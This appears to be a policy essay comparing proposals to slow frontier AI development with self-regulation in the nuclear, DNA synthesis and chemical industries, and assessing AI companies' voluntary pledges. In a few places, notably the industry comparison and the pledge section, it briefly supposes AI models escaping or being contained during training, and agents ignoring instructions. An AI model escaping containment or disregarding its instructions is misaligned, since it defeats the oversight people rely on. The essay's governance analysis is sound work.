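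This is a reasonable objection to mandatory assessments and audits if a law defines "frontier" too broadly. It is a much weaker objection to the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones, not to a small model that a company has adapted to sort invoices.

In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a different concern about self-interest, because the company proposing to set the pace was also in the lead. The concern has some merit. If only the leader in the earlier example waits three months, its lead falls from six months to three, but if a law makes everyone wait, its lead stays at six. A leader therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a law, but that doesn't make the extra time less useful to the public.

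*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told both companies in September to slow down by themselves, without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to a system of government approval.

Liability could in principle solve the prisoner's dilemma. In the two-developer example, suppose each developer that races must pay 300 in damages if there is a disaster, while one that waits pays nothing. With a 20% chance of disaster, racing costs an extra 60 on average. If its rival waits, a developer now earns 20 by racing and 50 by waiting. If its rival races, it loses 20 by racing and earns 0 by waiting. Waiting is therefore the better choice in both cases. But this works only if courts can establish who caused the disaster and the company can pay. If a company can pay no more than 100, racing costs it only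 an extra 20 on average and is again the better choice. Liability is therefore weakest for disasters that cause more damage than any company could pay for, which are the ones that people who want to slow AI down worry about most.

### Does a holdout abroad make a pause futile?

Even if Congress passed Amodei's plan, it would not bind developers in China. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A broader argument is that any slowdown is futile, because if a foreign developer will reach the same capability anyway, waiting only changes who gets there first.

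A law that binds only American companies can allow a longer useful wait, even if Chinese developers don't slow down. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. Acting alone, the leader can give the public up to two extra months before the American rival catches up. If a law makes all American companies wait, the public can gain up to six months before the Chinese developer catches up.

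The lead over Chinese developers is uncertain. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability. This is a rough guide to the lead, since the best open-weight model it tested was Chinese, but it is weak evidence about unpublished models or the ability to do AI research. On Lifland's figures, the 60- to 90-day wait would delay automated AI research by about two months, which fits within that lead. The later milestone would slip by 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up most or all of it. Slowing the leader may also slow its followers, at least those that distill its models, so a month of waiting might shorten the lead by less than a month.

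A developer can also use its lead to work on safety. Amodei argues that researchers can learn how alignment fails by studying today's models, which are capable enough for this in a way that those of 2023 were not, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The work may make even the foreign holdout's model safer if it produces methods that anyone can use, but not if it only improves the leader's own model.

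A developer that leads by only a few months cannot slow down for a year or two and stay ahead. Amodei's September plan partly addresses this by combining talks with China and continued export controls, which are meant to keep the lead long. Lifland thinks even a year or two would not be enough. On that view, making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement.

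Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. But three months of unsuccessful talks could cut a six-month lead to three. Someone who expects a few months of safety work to make a large difference will want to keep those months for that work. Using them to seek an agreement loses little if the problem needs many years, as others think.

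## How did the nuclear and gene synthesis industries deal with firms that might refuse?

American nuclear operators and companies that make DNA to order both set up voluntary safety regimes, partly because one careless firm could damage its whole industry. Every American nuclear operator joined, but only about a tenth of known DNA suppliers visibly screen their orders. The nuclear operators were few, shared an insurer and needed a government licence, while the DNA suppliers number in the hundreds and sell across borders.

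### Why nuclear operators saw themselves as hostages

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission advised the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, that the industry had until then "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

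Nuclear industry leaders believed that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from that view. Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Operators also had a financial stake in one another's plants, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a very large accident. Devanney, who supports INPO, describes them as in effect one another's insurers.

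Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". A shared fear can therefore bring a fragmented industry together quickly, although INPO took most of a decade to show that it could discipline a member.

### Inspection by peers

By 2010, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site examining maintenance, training and how well the staff learned from mistakes. It also watched operators deal with simulated problems. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two.

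INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, in a private room, INPO's president read out every grade to the heads of the 26 utilities. About 40% of the grades were 1 and 10% to 15% were 3 or 4. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO announced only the sites with a 1.

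The public never saw the grades. INPO's officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid with inspectors. But INPO's secrecy could also leave the public unaware of safety problems. In about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC did not issue a public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry in private. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

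INPO was also well funded. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors, and it paid its 400 staff salaries comparable to the industry's. INPO executive Jeff Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Membership would roughly pay for itself if it prevented one such shutdown per reactor every ten years.

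### The insurer and the regulator behind INPO

INPO has no legal authority over its members, and in principle any utility could leave. The practical obstacle is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company through which plant owners insure themselves against on-site damage and lost power. NEIL requires each owner to be an active member of INPO or to show how it will arrange equally good oversight. When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, no owner had tried the alternative to membership. The commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss ending coverage for any utility that left INPO.

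NEIL is a chokepoint, meaning a supplier, platform or insurer that many producers depend on and that can impose a condition on all of them. It also rewards good performance by charging lower premiums to sites with the best INPO grades.

The regulator, the NRC, adds a second kind of pressure. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, and by 1991 the NRC required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's reports. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked trouble with an agency that could close its plant. Under both kinds of pressure, every licence holder has remained a member since INPO began, and INPO counts 22 members.

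Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant was INPO's hardest test. In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" there, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology*. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters describing its concerns, but it was not satisfied with the plant's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

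More than three years passed between the first warning and the change of management. Peer pressure alone did not fix the plant, and the shutdown order gave the company a much stronger reason to listen. INPO found the problem, pressed the regulator to act, and prevented the company from restarting with a weak plan.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

Performance improved greatly after 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, gave in 2010.

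| Measure | 1980s | About 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Power produced, as a share of the maximum | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | About 7 | None at the average reactor |
| Workers' routine radiation exposure (1980s = 100) | 100 | About 17 |

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC was also conducting thousands of inspections a year, and operators were gaining experience. The two bodies' work overlapped so much that in 1982 the NRC cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which some NRC staff considered more comprehensive than their own.

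The best evidence that INPO made a difference is that, during its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had resolved particular safety problems. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. That finding depends on assumptions about what the plants would otherwise have done. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can reliably say how much.

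The utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives make up its board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has asked whether this compromises INPO's impartiality, and has criticised some inspections as too lenient. Place answers in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the executives expect INPO to be demanding. This is plausible as long as each executive fears an accident at another company's plant more than a bad grade for their own.

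New companies may not share that fear. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. Oklo hoped to join, perhaps that year, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Most of the companies exploring new reactors have never built one, so they have not seen membership pay for itself. Insurers can also put little pressure on a firm with no plant to insure.

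The NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That would be a poor reason to inspect a newcomer's plant less often if the company had not joined INPO.

### How DNA suppliers check their orders

A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a supplier as text and receive the DNA by post. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could try to obtain part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare them with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, then check that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for anything the software flags. A person usually has to examine doubtful matches, which makes screening expensive when many of them are false alarms.

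*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the gene synthesis industry took several attempts to agree on a common approach. In 2006, a journalist had a short fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London, which showed suppliers how badly a scandal could hurt them all. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five German firms formed another in 2007.

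In 2009, two large suppliers proposed a cheaper method in which software would check orders against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. Critics said this was weaker than what many firms already did, and the journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". The method's supporters withdrew it within months. That November, the same two suppliers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

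Through its protocol, the consortium asks members to screen both the sequence and the customer. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), the protocol sets common baselines for how close a match must be to count, when to refer an order for further review, and what records to keep. Without common rules, a buyer could look for the member with the loosest ones.

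The consortium has said in the past that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Both figures can be roughly right if a few large firms do most of the business.

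Most of these holdouts have not refused to screen. Zakaria and colleagues explain that many suppliers work in countries without a policy on screening, cannot easily afford it, or do not know which of several frameworks to follow. But a supplier that skips screening can also charge less and deliver faster than competitors that screen.

### Why the supplier that does not screen matters most

Commitments that cover most of the market by sales can give a false sense of safety, because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier and can easily send the same order elsewhere.

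Each additional gene synthesis supplier that screens orders helps against buyers who pick a supplier at random, but not against those who know which suppliers do not screen. The same is true of attackers choosing among AI models.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, includes two goals among its aims for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and bad actors should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. These goals are in tension because a public list of firms that screen helps honest customers choose a responsible supplier, but also helps bad actors work out which firms to approach instead.

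Screening can fail even at suppliers that have adopted it. In one test cited by Zakaria and colleagues, most suppliers, including most of the consortium members tested, failed to stop orders that screening is meant to catch. Signing the consortium's protocol is therefore weaker evidence of protection than a good grade from INPO inspectors.

### Free tools, funding conditions and laws

Making screening cheap is one way to reach firms that have never been asked. The Common Mechanism is a free screening tool whose developers drew on experts from four continents. It is hosted in Switzerland so that it does not appear to belong to any one country's system. The tool removes much of the cost for small suppliers, but it gives reluctant ones no reason to use it. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* concludes that suppliers need further incentives, particularly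 outside the United States.

The US government has tried to use its research budget to give suppliers an incentive to screen. It published voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. That requirement was due to begin in April 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

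The new policy is much stricter than a pledge, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which gives universities a reason to check what their staff buy.

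| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |
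| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, if the law passes | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |

In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that the British government planned tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology.

The main gap in the American policy is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen them all, but one with only privately funded customers has little reason to start. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening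 but doubts that NIST has secure funding for its part.

The policy could still influence suppliers abroad. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign firms would have to screen to keep their American customers. Their estimate is for rules that apply to the whole American market, so a policy limited to federally funded buyers will probably affect fewer orders. China has no national guidance on screening, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the consortium and attest that they follow its standards.

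Two bills in Congress would extend gene synthesis screening to private orders. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026, and the House version followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Major American suppliers support a law that covers the whole market. They already pay for screening, so a law would mostly add costs for competitors that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a law could also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales.

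### Which of the two AI developers resemble

AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some ways and the DNA suppliers in others, so the nuclear industry's success would be hard to repeat in full.

| Factor | US nuclear operators | DNA suppliers | AI developers are closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 in 2010 | More than 700 | Nuclear, at the frontier |
| Cost of entry | Billions of dollars | Far lower | Nuclear for the strongest models, DNA for copies |
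| Market | National | Global | DNA |
| Shared insurer | Yes | No | DNA |
| Regulator able to step in | Yes, for every plant | Only in some places, for some orders | DNA in the US, somewhere between in the EU |
| Commercial benefit of joining | Large | Small | Mixed |

Full participation is less likely when there are more firms. If each firm were 99% likely to join, whatever the others did, all 26 nuclear operators would join 77% of the time, but all 700 DNA suppliers would join less than once in a thousand times. Full participation is realistic for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and twenty have signed the Seoul commitments. Their leaders could sit in one room and hear one another's grades, as the heads of the nuclear operators do. People who run altered open-weight models could not, because there are far too many of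 them and nobody has a list of who they are.

The cost of entry determines how much warning an industry has of a new holdout. Nobody can build a nuclear plant unnoticed, so INPO has years to recruit a new operator. Starting a DNA supply company takes much less money, and a laboratory can avoid suppliers by making DNA on a benchtop machine. The new American policy requires only new machines to block unauthorised jobs. Makers of machines already in laboratories, like developers of downloaded AI models, can no longer add a safeguard that the owner doesn't want.

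Training a frontier model from scratch is expensive, which supports the comparison with the nuclear industry. But an open-weight model can match the leading models' hacking ability within months and then spread to anyone with suitable hardware. INPO's members do not face this problem because reactors are hard to copy.

A nuclear company also cannot move its reactor beyond the reach of American regulators and insurers. Suppliers can send DNA by post and AI models over the internet, so a customer can choose one in a country with weaker rules. Competition also makes cooperation harder. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost few customers by teaching a neighbour to run its plant better. AI developers, like DNA suppliers, compete directly, and a rival's inspector might learn something valuable. The oil spill commission saw the same difficulty for oil companies,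 which worried about trade secrets and competition law.

No insurer has the power over AI developers that NEIL has over nuclear plants, so a developer could refuse to join a pledge without losing the insurance it needs to stay in business. DNA suppliers can likewise ignore the consortium and continue to trade.

The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. Its examples included a voluntary American programme, begun in 2004, that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices.

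AI developers in the United States are closer to the banks and the DNA suppliers than to the nuclear operators, because they need no federal licence to train or release a model and the White House has announced no penalty for breaking the Accord. An American equivalent of INPO could identify a developer with serious safety problems, as INPO did at Peach Bottom, but there would be no equivalent of the NRC to shut that developer down. The European Union, by contrast, can fine developers that break its AI Act.

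Nuclear operators also had more to gain than gene synthesis firms. A reactor that runs at 91% of its maximum output produces 44% more electricity than one that runs at 63%, so an inspection that prevented breakdowns made money as well as improving safety. Screening DNA orders lowers a firm's risk of a scandal or lawsuit, but otherwise it mostly adds cost and delay. For AI developers, the benefit depends on the safety measure. They improve their product by finding out why an agent ignores its instructions, but not by turning away suspicious customers.

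The most important difference may be that nuclear accidents are unintentional, whereas the people DNA screening is meant to stop will look for a supplier that does not screen. If one utility had stayed out of INPO, inspections would still have prevented accidents at the other plants, even though the whole industry's reputation depended on its least safe plant. The nuclear industry, which achieved full participation, therefore needed it less for public safety than the gene synthesis industry, which did not.

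AI developers face both problems. If a few of them stayed out of an AI version of INPO, its inspections would still help prevent models from escaping during training, but would do much less to stop people determined to misuse them.

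## Is a weak pledge that everyone signs better than a strict one that some refuse?

A strict pledge that four of five developers keep will usually do more good than a weak one that all five sign. The weak pledge can do better when the outcome depends on the least careful developer, but only if it gets that developer to take a precaution it would otherwise skip. In the chemical industry, a code without penalties does not seem to have reduced its members' pollution, and firms with worse records were more likely to belong.

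### What a promise adds

A company can easily keep a promise to do what it already planned. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far countries depart from what they would have done without it.

Scholars had found that countries mostly keep their treaties, although hardly anyone enforces them. Downs and colleagues responded by comparing this with a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have chosen easier music, and governments can likewise sign treaties that require little of them. Countries made most of their emissions cuts under the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before they ratified it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious and had more compliance problems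 than any other arms control agreement. Japan's battleship *Yamato*, for example, was 95% heavier than announced.

Downs and colleagues' model of a trade agreement explains why deeper deals need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut them, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word, and deeper cuts make cheating more tempting. A 5% cut holds if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. This reasoning applies to prisoner's dilemmas, and Downs and colleagues accept that enforcement would matter much less if most agreements were closer to assurance games.

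Organizations that draft voluntary AI pledges have few ways to penalize companies, so both strict and weak terms have drawbacks. Strict terms may drive companies away, as when Meta refused to sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI on the grounds that it went beyond the law. Other companies may sign and quietly fall short. Weak terms attract more signatures but may change very little.

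### Four strict signatories or five weak ones

Suppose five equally large developers can each put up to 8 units of effort into a precaution, and each would put in 2 without any pledge. A weak pledge requires 3 units, and all five sign. A strict pledge requires 8 units, and four sign while the fifth still puts in 2. The table shows the level of protection under four rules: the average, the minimum, and two weaker-link rules between them. A lower ρ gives more weight to the least careful developer.

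| How contributions combine | No pledge | Weak pledge, five sign | Strict pledge, four sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ρ = 1) | 2 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Weaker link (ρ = −1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Weaker link (ρ = −5) | 2 | 3 | 2.76 |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The strict pledge adds almost five times as much protection as the weak one if protection depends on the developers' average contribution. If it depends on the minimum contribution, the weak pledge is better, because the holdout still contributes only 2 and the strict pledge therefore adds nothing.

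The strict pledge does not need high coverage to win under the average. If developers contribute b without a pledge, the weak pledge asks for w and the strict one for s, the strict pledge does more good when its coverage is above:

(w − b) / (s − b)

In this example, the strict pledge does better than the weak one if it covers more than one-sixth of the activity, or about 17%. If the weak pledge asked for 6 units instead of 3, the strict one would need to cover more than two-thirds. Even if the four strict signatories delivered only half of the extra effort they had promised, the average would be 4.4, still above the weak pledge's 3.

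A strict pledge among willing developers therefore suits containing models during training. For the security of model weights, which comes closer to the minimum rule, a modest standard that the most careless developer accepts may be better, but it has to require more than that developer already does. If the weak pledge required 2 units, all five developers could sign and keep it without changing anything.

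The two pledges can also coexist. If four developers sign the strict one and the fifth signs only the weak one, the average is 7 and the minimum is 3, so the combination is at least as good as either pledge alone under every rule in the table. This assumes that outsiders can tell who signed which pledge. If they can't, the fifth developer may get the same credit as the other four for much less work.

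### The chemical industry's code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made every member adopt it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little the programme could enforce. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, so it could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Companies also graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled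 anyone for falling short.

Most chemical companies did not belong to the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which was not possible for the nuclear operators. King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took the emissions each plant had to report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and line of business. The 130 to 160 members in the sample owned about a third of the plants.

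King and Lenox found no evidence that members of the programme cut their emissions faster than non-members. In some calculations members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant in those that allowed for lasting differences between firms. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large cuts that had nothing to do with the programme.

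Non-members also improved faster after 1989 than before, while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms outside it, in which case non-members responded to the pledge more than members did.

A comparison like this can mislead if firms join for reasons that also affect their pollution. A firm that expects trouble cutting its emissions might join to get advice, which would make the programme look worse than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because a firm joins as a whole, the study could use conditions at a firm's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example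 of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but that pressure would not directly change pollution in Louisiana.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this would cancel nearly four years of that decline. The estimate assumes that a firm's plants do not share cleaner technology with one another. The size of the increase is also uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the calculation. The finding that membership brought no improvement is firmer, because both teams reached it using different methods.

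The best evidence in the programme's favour concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A simpler method that matched similar plants gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents. Firms may have used the programme's advice on accidents because explosions are expensive and hard to hide. They had less to gain from cutting emissions that few people would notice.

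### What outside certification changed

*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the chemical industry answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and to security rules with outside verification. From 2005, every member of Responsible Care had to be certified by an outside body.

Third-party certification has had disappointing measured results, even though it should have fixed the main weakness of voluntary programs. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on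 how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested the programme, is more positive. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal report that credits the research with helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise". The later studies give little support to that view, at least for emissions and accidents. King also writes that effective programmes tend to have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. Certification supplied only the checks, and an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting targets without making those targets stricter.

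### How careless firms share a good name

King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Large and well-known firms were also more likely to belong, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

A dirty firm gains more from membership than a clean one. It has more to learn from other members, and it faces more lawsuits and protests, so it benefits more from being able to say that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen" because membership makes firms look alike. The smoke screen works only while outsiders cannot easily check what each firm does.

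Suppose five of ten companies are careful, and outsiders cannot tell which. If only the careful ones sign a pledge, outsiders can identify them by their signatures. If all ten sign, outsiders still cannot tell them apart. The careful companies then lose their reputational reason to pay for higher standards, and the careless ones gain a better reputation without raising theirs.

Economists distinguish adverse selection, in which the wrong firms join, from moral hazard, in which firms relax once they have joined. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both, along with free riding, and notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. King and Lenox found little sign that the membership got dirtier over time, so the dirtier firms were there from the beginning.

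Careful firms can still benefit from the shared name. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. That helps the other firms, but people living near their plants are safer only if the firms also behave better.

### An audited standard that few firms adopt

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, takes nearly the opposite approach. A firm has to review its environmental practices, plan how to correct problems and make particular people responsible. Certified sites also face a yearly audit. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, put the initial cost at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site. Firms pay partly for the reputation, which is valuable only because many others don't have the certificate.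 Potoski and Prakash point out that a club everyone joins does little to distinguish its members.

They studied 3,709 American sites subject to air pollution rules, of which 151, or 4%, had the certificate by the end of 2001. After adjusting for past violations, inspections and the reasons for joining, they estimated that certification cut the time a site spent in breach of the rules by about 25 days a year. Much of that estimate depends on these adjustments. Before them, the difference was only about four days a year, with certified sites in breach 11.4% of the time and other sites 12.5%.

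Unlike some government programmes, ISO 14001 admits firms with poor records. The estimated benefit was slightly smaller among sites that had never broken the rules, so excluding every firm with a poor record would have kept out some that improved most. Prakash and Potoski report in their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, that members also pollute less on average.

Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash in interviews that outside audits discouraged firms from shirking. But compulsory certification had no such visible effect on Responsible Care, so audits are probably only part of the explanation. The studies measured different things, and firms chose to adopt ISO 14001 with its audits, whereas chemical companies had to accept certification to stay in their trade association.

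ISO 14001's low uptake also limited what it could achieve. If 151 sites each saved 25 days, the average saving across all 3,709 was about one day. A pledge that every site signed would have matched that by saving one day per site. Responsible Care might not have done so, given the pollution evidence, but the comparison shows that large gains at a few sites cannot make up for very low coverage.

### Did AI companies keep their White House commitments?

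Sixteen companies eventually signed the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

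The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% (25 of the 30 points) for OpenAI. Scores differed greatly between commitments, and companies often earned the easiest points for things they would probably have done anyway. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. The average was highest, at 92%, for marking AI-made images and sound, but half the companies had no models that make these and mostly got the points automatically.

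The commitment to protect model weights scored lowest. Eleven companies got zero, none got full marks, and the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies. Some of the eleven, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are not known mainly for developing models, so the promise may have had little to do with their business. One text has to fit very different companies, which is a drawback of broad pledges that the simple example leaves out.

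The first seven signatories averaged 69%, the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, and Apple joined last. The later group's lower average doesn't necessarily mean that late signatories care less. Inflection, which signed with the first group, scored only 37%, while the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The Forum's members are mostly very large companies with more staff to write and publish safety documents, which might explain their high scores just as well as greater commitment would.

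A developer that signs a pledge but does not comply is a hidden holdout, and its customers may wrongly think they are safer. When overall safety depends on the least careful developer, one hidden holdout can make the pledge fail even if every developer has signed it.

Public documents can show that a company has described a precaution in enough detail for others to question it, but a company's silence doesn't prove that it has done nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to explain how it guards its model weights. Under scoring based on public documents, a company with excellent but undisclosed security would get zero, and a company could earn the points by publishing a good policy that it ignored.

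Wang and colleagues also gave credit for useful steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores therefore measure disclosure, and could understate or overstate safety. We also can't tell from them how much the companies would have done without the pledge, so they don't measure its depth.

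Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, written for particular kinds of company, and a public report on each promise after, say, six months. These reports would make it easier to find companies that sign but don't comply. Outsiders would still need to check the reports, since each company would write its own.

### Are the pledges of 2026 too weak?

The French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call of November 2026 lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reports. There is some support for this criticism in the text, which sets no shared limits on risk, so two developers could both honour it while one released a model the other considered far too dangerous. Its promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" also lets a company decide that an evaluation is not appropriate.

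The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further than Responsible Care in some respects. It called for an external auditor from the start, while Responsible Care took sixteen years to require outside certification. But as in Responsible Care, each company writes its own minimum standards, and the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board. The chemical industry's experience suggests that auditing such standards may change little unless someone outside the company can see the results or object to the standards.

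How much the Accord changes a company's behavior also depends on what the company was already doing. OpenAI monitored its models during training and worked with outside testers before it signed, so the pledge may have required little change there. A company that did neither would have to make real changes. The companies that have to change the most may also be the most tempted to break the pledge.

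In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and American rules for medical devices. In Rost's judgement, the voluntary commitments of frontier developers are the weakest of the six. Rost includes them because they currently govern the most capable systems, so the practical alternative to a weak pledge may be no rule at all.

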